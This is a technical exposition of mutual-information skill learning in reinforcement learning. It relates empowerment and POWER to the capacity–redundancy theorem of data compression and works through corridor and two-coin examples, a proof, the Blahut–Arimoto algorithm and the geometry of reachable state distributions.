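# Mutual-information skill learning as minimax preparation for adversarially chosen rewards

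## Preparing an agent before its reward is known

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards and changes its behaviour to collect more of them. A designer normally writes the reward function before training starts. Unsupervised reinforcement learning instead splits training into two phases and introduces the reward function only in the second. In the formulation of *The Laplacian Keyboard* (2026), the agent interacts with the environment for M steps without reward, then receives a reward function and has N steps to do well on it, with N much smaller than M. The difficulty is deciding what the agent should learn in the first phase.

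Mutual-information skill learning (MISL) is one family of methods for preparing an agent before its reward is known. The agent learns a collection of behaviours, or skills, that an observer could tell apart by the states the agent visits. Although this objective does not involve reward, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) proved in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* that it helps the agent prepare for one in a specific sense. Under a particular model of how the agent adapts later, the average of its skills is the best starting point against the least favourable reward function.

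### States, policies and returns

Suppose an agent is in a corridor of three cells: left, middle and right. At each time step it can move one cell left or right, or stay where it is, and a move into a wall has no effect. The corridor is a small Markov decision process (MDP), a model made of states, actions and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A full MDP also has a reward function $r$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

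What matters about a policy, for everything that follows, is where it spends its time. Its discounted state distribution, or occupancy, is

$$\rho(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the weights add up to one. Equivalently, $\rho$ is the distribution of the agent's final state if each run ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step.

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent starts in the middle cell, and the entries of $\rho$ follow the cells from left to right. The policy "go left and stay there" has $\rho = (0.9, 0.1, 0)$, because the first time step, spent in the middle, has a tenth of the weight. "Go right and stay there" has $(0, 0.1, 0.9)$, and never moving has $(0, 1, 0)$. Let $P(s)$ be the set of all state distributions that some policy can produce starting from state $s$. For the middle cell, $P(s)$ is the triangle with those three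 distributions as corners.

The expected return then takes a very simple form. If the reward depends only on the state, it is a list of numbers, one per state, and

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t)\Big] = \sum_s \rho(s)\,r(s) = \rho\cdot r.$$

With a reward of 1 in the left cell and 0 elsewhere, going left earns 0.9 and staying in the middle earns 0. More generally, $\rho$ determines the policy's score on every possible reward function that depends only on the state. This restriction loses little generality because, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out, the state can include the previous action.

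Regret measures how much a policy leaves on the table:

$$\text{regret}(\rho, r) = \max_{\rho^+\in P(s)}\rho^+\cdot r \;-\; \rho\cdot r.$$

Staying in the middle has regret 0.9 on the left-cell reward. A policy that tosses a fair coin at the start to choose which end to go to has regret 0.45.

### Average-case and worst-case preparation

With unlimited computing, the agent could work out the best policy for every reward function in advance and look up the right one once the reward is known. Real systems have limited computing, so they will be less prepared for some reward functions than for others, and we need a way to score this tradeoff.

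The obvious way to prepare an agent for an unknown reward is to maximize its expected return over a probability distribution on reward functions, as Ollivier (2025) does in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*. In this "zero-shot" setting, the agent computes a short description of the reward when it arrives and immediately runs the policy that matches the description. The true distribution of future tasks is usually unknown, so Ollivier works with deliberately uninformative ones. One is white noise, in which each state's reward is random and independent of the others, and another places a single reward at a random goal state. He proves that an agent can directly optimize the expected return under such distributions. They may not resemble the tasks that people will eventually set, and Ollivier suggests a mixture of them as the best chance of covering those tasks.

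The alternative is to score a preparation by the reward function on which it does worst. In the corridor, suppose the reward is equally likely to be at either end and the agent has to commit to a policy beforehand. Going left has regret 0 half the time and 0.9 the other half, an average of 0.45. The coin toss has regret 0.45 in both cases. The two policies therefore tie on average regret, but the worst-case criterion favours the coin toss because its worst regret is 0.45 rather than 0.9. This criterion also doesn't require guessing how likely each reward is. Its drawback is that it is pessimistic, since the worst reward function may be one that nobody would ever write down.

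Multiplying a reward function by a thousand also multiplies the regret by a thousand, so the worst-case regret of a fixed policy over all reward functions is infinite unless the agent has no real choice to make. Eysenbach and colleagues instead score the agent after it has adapted to the reward, adding the remaining regret to a penalty for how far its state distribution had to move. They contrast this with meta-learning, which also looks for a good starting point but typically assumes access to a distribution of training tasks and studies average performance. *SEMDICE* (2025) uses the same criterion to support a different preparation, a policy that spreads its visits over the states as evenly as it can.

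### Skills as a communication channel

The charge for moving is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log-ratio of two distributions:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_s p(s)\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

The divergence of $p$ from $q$ is zero only when the two are equal, and it is infinite when $p$ gives weight to a state that $q$ rules out. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. The order of the arguments matters. The divergence of the go-left distribution from the coin-toss distribution $(0.45, 0.1, 0.45)$ is $0.9\ln 2$, or about 0.62 nats. In the opposite direction it is infinite, because the go-left policy never visits the right cell.

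A skill is one policy from a learned collection, and a label $z$ selects it. Let $p(z)$ be the probability of choosing each label, $\rho(s\mid z)$ the state distribution of the skill it selects, and $\bar\rho(s) = \sum_z p(z)\rho(s\mid z)$ the average over skills. The mutual information between label and state is the average divergence of the skills from that average:

$$I(s;z) = \sum_z p(z)\,D\big(\rho(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,\bar\rho\big).$$

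The mutual information between skill and state measures how much an observer who sees one visited state learns about which skill is running. For go-left and go-right with equal probability, it is 0.62 nats. If the state always identified the skill, it would be $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. It is lower because each skill places a tenth of its weight on the middle cell, where the observer learns nothing.

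Information theory has a standard picture for this arrangement. A sender picks an input, a channel turns it into an output, possibly with noise, and a receiver tries to recover the input. A skill collection is such a channel, with the label as input, the visited state as output, and the policies together with the environment's dynamics in between. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

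$$C = \max_{p(z)} I(s;z).$$

Adding "stay in the middle" to the corridor's two skills raises the capacity to 0.87 nats, with label probabilities close to a third each. No other collection of skills starting from the middle cell has a higher capacity.

The MISL objective is this same maximization. In practice, an algorithm trains one neural network that takes the label as an extra input, and adjusts the network's weights and sometimes the label probabilities. Eysenbach and colleagues analyse a simpler model in which $z$ stands for the weights and the label together. Every policy is then available from the start, and learning means assigning probabilities to policies. Almost all policies receive zero probability, and those that don't are the skills. The analysis ignores the fact that a real network with limited capacity may not be able to represent all of them.

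### Empowerment

The idea of treating an agent's influence as a channel is older than skill learning. In 2005 Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, were looking for a utility function that would suit any organism or robot without task-by-task design. They proposed the capacity of the channel from a sequence of $n$ actions to the sensor reading that follows it:

$$\mathcal{E}_n = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_{t+n}).$$

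Empowerment is zero when the agent's actions make no difference that it can perceive. In a deterministic world, it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. From the middle of the corridor, the agent can be in any of three cells after one step, so its empowerment is $\ln 3$, about 1.10 nats. From an end, it can be in two, which gives $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. Over two steps, empowerment is $\ln 3$ from every cell, so whether it differs between cells depends on the chosen horizon.

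Empowerment also depends on what the agent's sensor registers. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, an agent on an infinite grid has a five-step empowerment of 4.11 nats, the natural logarithm of the 61 cells it can reach. Near a box it can push, its empowerment rises to as much as 5.40 nats, because it can also control the box's position. If its sensor does not register the box, its empowerment is 4.11 nats everywhere.

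*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) adapts this definition to skill learning with two changes. The input becomes a skill label instead of a fixed list of actions, so the agent can react to what happens along the way. The output becomes the state reached at a random stopping time, and this state has exactly the distribution $\rho$. Empowerment at a state is then the capacity of the best skill collection that starts there. In the corridor, it is still higher in the middle cell (0.87 nats) than at either end (0.78), and the definition no longer requires choosing a number of steps.

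The term "empowerment" now refers to two easily confused quantities. Capdepuy had already separated them in his 2010 doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, where capacity is the information an agent could send with some controller, which may be far more than it sends with the one it has. Ji and colleagues use "potential empowerment" for the capacity available at a state and "effective empowerment" for the mutual information that a particular skill set achieves from that state. An agent in the middle of the corridor that knows only go-left and go-right has an effective empowerment of 0.62 nats and a potential empowerment of 0.87. If it knows only how to stand still, its effective empowerment is zero, but its potential empowerment is unchanged. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) make a related point in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge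 Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*: the maximizing input in the definition serves to score a state and does not predict what anyone in that state will do.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hiker on a mountain with trails on every side. Maximizing potential empowerment takes the hiker to the peak, where all the trails are open, and keeps the hiker there. Maximizing effective empowerment produces a set of skills that each descend by a different trail. MISL maximizes effective empowerment, usually from one fixed start state. This pushes effective empowerment towards that state's capacity but gives the agent no incentive to find a state with higher capacity. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) instead trains a policy on a discounted empowerment reward before the task is known, and reports faster learning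 on a variety of later tasks. Results for methods that reward empowerment directly do not necessarily apply to MISL, or vice versa.

### Attainable utility and the two questions

A second line of work measures an agent's position by the return it could achieve. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses "attainable utility" for the optimal value of a reward function, the highest expected return any policy can achieve from a given state. In the notation used here, this is $\max_{\rho\in P(s)}\rho\cdot r$, up to the factor $1-\gamma$. The paper penalizes actions that change attainable utility in order to discourage side effects.

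Attainable utility is defined for a single reward function. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define POWER by averaging it over a distribution of reward functions. They also subtract the reward of the current state, which the agent cannot influence, and rescale so that the value stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If each cell of the corridor draws its reward independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, POWER is 0.75 in the middle and about 0.74 at an end.

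So POWER and empowerment rank the corridor's cells in the same order, and both depend on the environment only through the reachable set $P(s)$. POWER's definition requires a distribution over rewards, whereas empowerment's doesn't involve rewards. Eysenbach and colleagues' theorem seems to connect the two, since it equates a capacity with a worst case over reward functions.

That raises two questions. The first is which rewards MISL is optimal against, with what kind of adaptation, and compared with which other preparations. The second is whether the theorem makes empowerment a worst-case form of attainable utility, and so a worst-case counterpart to POWER. The second calls for caution because the theorem equates capacity with a regret plus a cost of adapting, which is better when small, whereas attainable utility is better when large.

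## The capacity–redundancy theorem in data compression

Eysenbach and colleagues' guarantee relies on a 1970s theorem about data compression. An engineer has to fix a code before knowing which of several sources will produce the data, much as an agent has to learn its skills before knowing the reward. According to the theorem, the best code's worst-case increase in average length from not knowing the source equals the capacity of a channel.

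### The cost of coding for the wrong source

A source is a probability distribution $p$ over a finite set of outcomes, which may be single letters or whole messages. A lossless code gives every outcome its own string of binary digits, and a good one gives the short strings to the likely outcomes. The strings cannot all be short. For a decoder to read a run of them without separators, their lengths $L(x)$ have to satisfy Kraft's inequality,

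$$\sum_x 2^{-L(x)}\le 1,$$

so each short string uses up a large share of a fixed budget.

If a code's lengths $L(x)$ satisfy $\sum_x 2^{-L(x)}=1$, then $q(x)=2^{-L(x)}$ is a probability distribution. Conversely, any distribution $q$ defines the code lengths $-\log_2 q(x)$, apart from rounding to whole digits. The rounding matters little when each outcome is a long message. Shamir's *Universal Lossless Compression with Unknown Alphabets* therefore treats choosing a code and choosing a distribution as the same problem.

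In nats, the length of the string for $x$ is $-\ln q(x)$. If the data come from $p$, the expected length is smallest when $q=p$, and that minimum is the entropy $H(p)=-\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$. A code built for some other $q$ has an expected excess length of

$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x)-H(p)=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}=D(p\,\|\,q).$$

This excess is the redundancy of the code. Take four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. An optimal code gives them strings of 1, 2, 3 and 3 digits, which average 1.75 digits. A code designed for four equally likely letters spends 2 digits on each, so its redundancy is 0.25 bits, or about 0.17 nats. In coding terms, the KL divergence can be infinite because a code that gives a possible outcome zero probability has no string for it.

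### The theorem

Suppose the engineer knows only that the source belongs to a family of distributions $p_\theta$, where $\theta$ is a label. A single $q$ cannot match them all, so the engineer might look for the code whose worst redundancy is smallest:

$$R=\min_q\max_\theta D(p_\theta\,\|\,q).$$

Yagli, Altuğ and Verdú (2017), in *Minimax Rényi Redundancy*, describe the minimax redundancy $R$ as a zero-sum game in which the code designer picks $q$ and nature picks $\theta$. Geometrically, $R$ is the information radius of the family, the smallest worst-case divergence from its members to a single distribution, and the best $q$ is the centre.

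The family is also a channel, with the label as input and the data as output. Write $I_w$ for the mutual information when the labels have probabilities $w(\theta)$, and $C=\max_w I_w$ for the capacity, as with skills. The capacity–redundancy theorem is the equation

$$R=C.$$

Roughly, if data reveal a lot about their source, the possible sources must differ a lot, so no single code fits them all well. Capacity is at most $\ln m$ for a family of $m$ sources, because a label with $m$ possible values carries at most that much information. It is also at most $\ln n$ for $n$ outcomes, because the uniform code's redundancy never exceeds $\ln n$.

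### The proof

Let $\bar p_w=\sum_\theta w(\theta)p_\theta$ be the mixture of the sources with weights $w$. For any code $q$,

$$\ln\frac{p_\theta(x)}{q(x)}=\ln\frac{p_\theta(x)}{\bar p_w(x)}+\ln\frac{\bar p_w(x)}{q(x)}.$$

Now average over the outcomes of each source, and then over the sources with weights $w$. The left side becomes the average redundancy of $q$. The first term on the right becomes the average divergence of the sources from their mixture, which is the mutual information. The second term doesn't involve $\theta$, and an outcome from a randomly chosen source has distribution $\bar p_w$, so this term becomes another divergence:

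$$\sum_\theta w(\theta)\,D(p_\theta\,\|\,q)=I_w+D(\bar p_w\,\|\,q).$$

(If $q$ rules out an outcome that the mixture allows, both sides are infinite.)

Most of the theorem follows from this identity. The last term is never negative, and it is zero only when $q=\bar p_w$. So if nature draws the source at random with weights that the engineer knows, the best code is the one built for the mixture, and its average redundancy is $I_w$. Nature's most damaging weights then cost the engineer

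$$\max_w\min_q\sum_\theta w(\theta)\,D(p_\theta\,\|\,q)=\max_w I_w=C.$$

In this version of the game, nature commits to its weights first and the engineer responds. In minimax redundancy, the engineer chooses $q$ first. Nature can then put all its weight on the worst source, so the largest average over $w$ equals the largest single divergence, and $R=\min_q\max_w\sum_\theta w(\theta)D(p_\theta\,\|\,q)$. The remaining step is to show that the order of play does not change the value.

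For every code and every choice of weights $w$, the worst-case redundancy is at least the weighted average, which is at least $I_w$. This proves one direction of the theorem, $R\ge C$, so no code has worst-case redundancy below the capacity.

*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012) proves the other direction, $R\le C$, with Sion's minimax theorem. The theorem allows the minimum and maximum to be swapped if the function is concave in the variable being maximized over, convex in the variable being minimized over, and continuous enough, and if the minimization is over a compact set. The average redundancy is linear in $w$ and convex in $q$, and the distributions over a finite set of outcomes form a compact set. Because divergences can be infinite, van Erven and Harremoës mix every $q$ with a little of the uniform distribution, which makes all the divergences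 finite, then swap the order and let the added amount shrink to zero. The proof requires only that the set of outcomes be finite. The family may have infinitely many members, as a reachable set of state distributions does, although the maximum over sources may then have to be a supremum.

### Why the sources in use are equally far from the centre

Let $q^*$ be a code that attains $R$ and let $w^*$ be weights that attain $C$. No source lies further than $C$ from $q^*$, so an average of their divergences cannot exceed $C$ either. With the identity, this gives

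$$C\;\ge\;\sum_\theta w^*(\theta)\,D(p_\theta\,\|\,q^*)\;=\;C+D(\bar p_{w^*}\,\|\,q^*).$$

The last divergence must therefore be zero, so $q^*=\bar p_{w^*}$. The centre of the family is the capacity-achieving mixture, which is unique even when several sets of weights attain the capacity.

The average divergence is now exactly $C$, and no individual divergence is larger than $C$, so every source with positive weight must have divergence exactly $C$ from the centre. Sources with zero weight have divergence at most $C$.

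The property also works as a test. For any trial weights $w$, the code for the mixture $\bar p_w$ has a worst redundancy of at least $R$, so

$$I_w\;\le\;C\;\le\;\max_\theta D(p_\theta\,\|\,\bar p_w).$$

If the sources with nonzero weight are all equally far from the mixture and no other source is farther away, the lower and upper bounds on capacity are equal and the weights are optimal.

Applying the identity with the weights $w^*$ shows that any other code $q$ has a worst redundancy of at least $C+D(q^*\,\|\,q)$, so a code can be close to optimal only if it is close to $q^*$. The best distribution is a mixture of the sources, even though the engineer was free to choose any distribution. Feder and Merhav (1998), in *Hierarchical Universal Coding*, report a stronger result from their earlier work, that for every code there is some mixture code that does at least as well on every source in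 the family at once. This is particular to KL divergence, and van Erven and Harremoës give an example in which the best centre under related divergences is not a mixture.

### A worked example with two coins

Suppose the source is either a coin with tails on both sides, which gives heads and tails with probabilities $(0,1)$, or a fair coin, with probabilities $(1/2,1/2)$. Information theorists call this pair a Z-channel, and Yagli and colleagues use it to illustrate their generalization of the theorem.

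A code built for either coin does badly on the other. The fair coin's code uses $\ln 2$ nats (about 0.693) per toss, all of which is redundant on the trick coin. The trick coin's code has no codeword for heads, so its redundancy on the fair coin is infinite.

Now give the fair coin weight $v$ and the trick coin weight $1-v$. The mixture is $(v/2,\,1-v/2)$, and the two divergences from it are

$$D_{\text{trick}}=-\ln\frac{2-v}{2},\qquad D_{\text{fair}}=-\tfrac12\ln\big(v(2-v)\big).$$

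By the equal-distance property, the two divergences are equal at the optimal $v$. Squaring gives $(2-v)^2/4=v(2-v)$, which simplifies to $2-v=4v$, so $v=2/5$. The optimal weights are therefore 3/5 on the trick coin and 2/5 on the fair one, and the centre is $(1/5,4/5)$. Both divergences equal the capacity, $\ln(5/4)$, or about 0.223 nats.

The code lengths confirm that the code for $(1/5,4/5)$ has the same redundancy on both coins. It uses 1.609 nats for heads and 0.223 for tails. The trick coin always lands tails and has zero entropy, so its redundancy is the full 0.223 nats. The fair coin takes 0.916 nats on average and has an entropy of 0.693, so its redundancy is also 0.223.

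These figures are for a single toss. If one coin produces a whole message, the outcomes are sequences of tosses, and the capacity rises with length because longer sequences make the coin easier to identify. The capacity is 0.387 nats for two tosses and 0.689 for ten, close to the ceiling of $\ln 2$. The redundancy per toss falls from 0.223 nats for one toss to 0.069 for ten. Not knowing which coin it is therefore adds at most $\ln 2$ nats in total, which is negligible for a long message.

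### Computing the centre with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

Larger families rarely allow a solution by hand. Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut each published an iterative method in 1972. It starts from positive weights on every source and repeats one update:

$$w_{\text{new}}(\theta)\;\propto\;w(\theta)\,\exp\!\big(D(p_\theta\,\|\,\bar p_w)\big).$$

Sources far from the current mixture gain weight, which pulls the mixture towards them. The weights stop changing when all the sources that still have weight are equally far from the mixture, as the equal-distance property requires. The mutual information never falls, because the logarithm of the weights' normalizing factor is at least the old value of $I_w$ and at most the new one.

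For the two coins, starting from equal weights, the algorithm gives:

| Updates | Weight on fair coin | $D_{\text{trick}}$ | $D_{\text{fair}}$ | $I_w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.288 | 0.144 | 0.2158 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.264 | 0.169 | 0.2201 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.249 | 0.188 | 0.2219 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.239 | 0.200 | 0.2226 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.2231 |

With equal weights, the trick coin is twice as far from the mixture as the fair coin, so it gains weight at the first update. Each update closes a little over a third of the remaining gap between the current and optimal weights. The test above also gives a stopping rule. After three updates, the capacity is between 0.2226 and 0.239 nats, so the current mixture code is at most about 0.017 nats worse than the best possible code.

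### From the worst source to most sources

In 1973 Davisson defined both orders of the game. Shamir recounts that Davisson connected the version in which nature moves first with channel capacity, and showed that the redundancy in the other version cannot be lower. Feder and Merhav name Gallager as the first to prove that the two are equal, while van Erven and Harremoës credit Gallager and Ryabko, whose papers both date from 1979. Davisson and Leon-Garcia used the equality in 1980 to find minimax codes, and Haussler later extended it to infinite sets of outcomes.

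A code cannot beat the worst-case bound by much on most sources, even if it accepts a poor result on the rest. Rissanen had already shown this for smooth families with finitely many parameters, where the bound essentially holds except on a set of parameter values whose volume shrinks to zero as the message gets longer. Merhav and Feder (1995), in *A strong version of the redundancy-capacity theorem of universal coding*, extended the result to general families. For any code $q$ and any $\delta>0$, the redundancy is at least $C-\delta$ on every source outside an exceptional set, and the capacity-achieving weights give that set a total weight below $e\cdot e^{-\delta}$.

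In their 1998 paper, Feder and Merhav give a short proof of a version that works for any weights $w$ and drops the factor $e$. Since the probabilities $q(x)$ add up to at most one,

$$1\;\ge\;\sum_\theta w(\theta)\sum_x p_\theta(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{\bar p_w(x)}\;\ge\;\sum_\theta w(\theta)\exp\!\big(D(p_\theta\,\|\,\bar p_w)-D(p_\theta\,\|\,q)\big).$$

The second step uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The exponent on the right is how much shorter $q$'s expected code length is than the mixture code's on source $\theta$. A positive quantity whose average is at most 1 exceeds $e^\delta$ with probability at most $e^{-\delta}$ (Markov's inequality), so the sources on which $q$ is shorter by more than $\delta$ have total weight at most $e^{-\delta}$. With the capacity-achieving weights on a finite family, the mixture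 code has redundancy exactly $C$ on every source with positive weight, and Merhav and Feder's theorem follows.

The theorem rules out more when the capacity is larger. If $C$ is 70 nats, no code can save more than 7 of them on more than about 0.1% of the sources by weight. With the two coins, the theorem rules out almost nothing. It allows exceptions of up to 80% of the weight, so the trick coin's own code can have zero redundancy on a source that carries 60%. The corridor's capacity of 0.87 nats is also too small for the theorem to rule out much.

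The theorem measures "most" by the capacity-achieving weights. Feder and Merhav warn that if these weights are zero on large parts of the family, the theorem remains correct but may be meaningless. They suggest using weights that nearly achieve capacity and are positive everywhere, where such weights exist. No and Weissman (2013) use the same measure of "most" in *Minimax Filtering Regret via Relations Between Information and Estimation*, which extends the theorem to estimating a signal from noisy observations. The warning is serious for skill learning because the optimal weights are zero on almost all policies, so "most" would cover only the skills themselves.

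Both versions of the theorem take the family of sources as given, and enlarging the family can raise the minimax redundancy. For a smooth family with $k$ free parameters and messages of $n$ symbols, the capacity grows like $(k/2)\ln n$. A biased coin has one parameter, while a binary source in which each symbol depends on the previous ten has 1,024. An engineer who uses a plain minimax code for the second kind of source therefore gets a redundancy guarantee about a thousand times weaker, even if the data come from a coin.

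Feder and Merhav analyse a way around this, which Ryabko had proposed for sources with memory. The engineer first builds the optimal mixture within each class of sources, then combines these mixtures with weights $\pi_i$. The combined distribution gives every sequence at least $\pi_i$ times the probability that the mixture for class $i$ gives it, so on a source from that class the redundancy is at most $C_i+\ln(1/\pi_i)$. With two equally weighted classes, encoding data from a coin takes at most $\ln 2$ nats more than it would if the engineer had prepared for coins alone.

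## Where information-maximizing skills lie among reachable behaviours

The capacity–redundancy theorem holds for any family of distributions. In skill learning, that family is the reachable set. Its shape determines which policies become skills, how many skills there can be, and for which rewards they work poorly.

### The shape of the reachable set

The reachable set is easiest to describe with actions included. Let $\rho(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time in which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, and let $s_0$ be the start state. A table of non-negative numbers $\rho(s,a)$ comes from some policy exactly when, for every state $s'$,

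$$\sum_a\rho(s',a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbf 1[s'=s_0]+\gamma\sum_{s,a}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\rho(s,a).$$

These equations are called flow constraints. The left side is the share of time spent in $s'$, and the right side adds the contributions from starting there and from moving or staying there after the previous step. In the corridor, go-left spends 0.9 of its time in the left cell, so the constraint for that cell is $0.9 = 0.9\,(0.1+0.9)$. Dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by its sum over actions in state $s$ recovers the policy.

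Adding up the constraints over all states shows that the entries of the table sum to one, so the solution set is bounded. A bounded set defined by finitely many linear equations and inequalities is a polytope. Summing over actions is a linear map, and the image of a polytope under a linear map is a polytope, so $P(s_0)$ is one too.

*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) credits the state-action result to Derman (1970) and shows that it depends on the agent seeing the full state. If the agent sees only part of the state and has no memory, polynomial inequalities exclude some of the polytope, and the remaining set need not have flat sides. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that the polytope also depends on the environment's dynamics and the start state.

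Because the constraints are linear, any weighted average of two solutions is also a solution. An agent can produce the average of $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, with weights $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, by tossing a weighted coin at the start and following $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$ from then on. That requires remembering the toss. Eysenbach and colleagues also give a policy that needs no memory:

$$\pi_\lambda(a\mid s)=\frac{\lambda\rho_1(s)\,\pi_1(a\mid s)+(1-\lambda)\rho_2(s)\,\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\lambda\rho_1(s)+(1-\lambda)\rho_2(s)}.$$

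In each state, this policy follows $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$ with probability proportional to how much each contributes to the time spent there. For example, suppose go-left and stay-in-the-middle are mixed equally. Go-left spends 0.1 of its time in the middle cell and stay-in-the-middle spends all of its time there, so the mixed policy leaves the middle with probability $0.05/0.55=1/11$ at each step. It spends 0.55 of its time in the middle, the same fraction as under the coin toss.

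### Optimal policies at the vertices

Every reachable distribution is a weighted average of the polytope's vertices. Its return $\rho\cdot r$ is the same weighted average of the vertices' returns, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Every state-dependent reward therefore has an optimal policy at a vertex.

Every vertex is also the unique optimum for some reward. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) defines a vertex as a point that is the unique maximizer of some linear function, and the coefficients of that function are a reward. In the corridor, a reward in the left cell makes go-left the unique optimum. If both end cells give the same reward, go-left and go-right tie, and so do all their mixtures. A distribution that is not a vertex can be optimal only when vertices tie in this way.

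Textbooks usually state the weaker result that some deterministic policy is always optimal. There can be far more deterministic policies than vertices. The corridor has three actions in each of three cells, and so 27 deterministic policies. When the agent starts in the middle, these policies produce only five different state distributions, partly because many differ only in cells the agent never reaches. (*Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) counts such duplicates for problems with a fixed number of steps.) Two of the five come from moving back and forth between the middle and one end, and they lie on the edges of the triangle. The other three are its vertices.

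Moving back and forth is a vertex if behaviours are described by their actions as well as the cells they visit. *Robust Reward Design* proves that the deterministic policies are exactly the vertices of the state-action polytope. Moving back and forth can be the only optimal behaviour if the reward is for taking particular actions, but not if it depends only on the cell.

Eysenbach and colleagues use these facts to define an ideal skill learner's task, the *vertex discovery problem*, which is to find the smallest set of policies that includes one for every vertex of the state polytope. An agent with such a set could handle any state-dependent reward by picking the best policy from it.

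### Which vertices become skills

Suppose a collection includes a skill that is not at a vertex, with probability $w$ and state distribution $\rho=\sum_i\lambda_i v_i$, where the $v_i$ are vertices. Replace it with the vertices themselves, giving $v_i$ probability $w\lambda_i$. The average over skills does not change, and the mutual information rises by

$$w\sum_i\lambda_i\,D(v_i\,\|\,\rho),$$

which is positive unless $\rho$ was a vertex all along. An optimal collection therefore contains only vertices, and every MISL skill is optimal for some reward.

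By the equal-distance property, every skill at the optimum is at divergence $C$ from the average state distribution, and no reachable distribution is further away. MISL therefore puts probability only on the vertices furthest from the average. For an agent that starts in the middle of the corridor, the average is $(0.29, 0.42, 0.29)$. All three vertices are 0.87 nats from it, whereas the state distribution from moving back and forth on the left is only 0.35 nats away.

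The average of the skills can be a good starting point, close to every behaviour, even though maximizing mutual information pushes the skills apart. This is because the average moves as the skills' probabilities change. When go-left and go-right have equal probability, their average is $(0.45, 0.1, 0.45)$, and the furthest behaviour from it is staying in the middle, at 2.30 nats. Because that behaviour is so far from the average, adding it as a third skill raises the mutual information from 0.62 to 0.87 nats. Once it has about a third of the probability, the average has moved towards it, and the largest distance has fallen to 0.87 nats.

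Eysenbach and colleagues compare mutual-information skill learning to a facility location problem, such as siting a fire station so that the furthest house is as near as possible. The best site depends only on the outlying houses. By the capacity–redundancy theorem, finding the outlying behaviours and finding the best site are the same problem, with the same value.

### How many skills there can be

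The equal-distance property also limits the number of distinct skills. With $|S|$ states, the average state distribution has $|S|-1$ free coordinates, since its entries sum to one, and the common distance $C$ is one more unknown. Each skill adds one equation, setting its divergence from the average equal to $C$. With $|S|$ skills there are as many equations as unknowns, and adding another skill would normally leave the system with no solution.

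Eysenbach and colleagues rule out coincidences by assuming that the vertices are not "concyclic", meaning that no more than $|S|$ of them are equally far from a common distribution. Under this assumption, MISL learns at most $|S|$ distinct skills.

The condition can fail in symmetric environments. Suppose a start state has six actions, each leading to one of three rooms that the agent can never leave. Each action reaches the three rooms with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, in a different order for each action. By symmetry, all six actions are equally far from their average, so choosing each with probability 1/6 achieves capacity and gives six skills in an environment with four states.

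Three of those skills would have been enough, however. The orderings (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) have the same average as all six and achieve the same capacity. This is an instance of the classical result that a channel's capacity can always be achieved with no more inputs than outputs. Any weights on the equally distant vertices that reproduce the optimal average have mutual information $C$. By Carathéodory's theorem, a weighted average of points in $|S|-1$ dimensions is also a weighted average of at most $|S|$ of those points. So some optimal collection always has at most $|S|$ skills, with no condition on the vertices.

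Information theorists use this kind of bound for channels with a continuum of possible inputs. *On the Capacity-Achieving Input of the Gaussian Channel with Polar Quantization* (2022) applies it to a receiver with only $2^{b_1+b_2}$ possible outputs, and concludes that $2^{b_1+b_2}$ input points suffice. *The Binomial Channel* (2026) studies a sender who chooses the bias of a coin and a receiver who sees the number of heads in $n$ tosses. There are $n+1$ possible outputs, so some optimal input uses at most $n+1$ biases. The paper notes that other optimal inputs could still use more, even a continuous range, and rules this out by proving separately that at most $n+1$ biases are at the maximum distance from the centre. For this channel, that amounts to proving the condition that Eysenbach and colleagues assume.

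Designers often give the skill label many possible values, or a continuous range, hoping to learn more skills. Under the not-concyclic condition, once there are $|S|$ distinct skills, extra labels can only duplicate them. Duplicates are useful if the algorithm draws labels uniformly, because a skill with more labels gets more probability. Ji and colleagues show that a uniform distribution over a continuous range of labels can represent any skill probabilities, but one over a finite number of labels may not. Their two-label example is the channel of the trick coin and the fair coin, where equal weights give 0.216 nats instead of the maximum, 0.223.

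### An environment with three states and two skills

MISL may also learn fewer than $|S|$ skills. Eysenbach and colleagues plot a three-state environment in which MISL learns only two, because adding the third vertex as a skill would bring the skills closer to their average and lower the mutual information.

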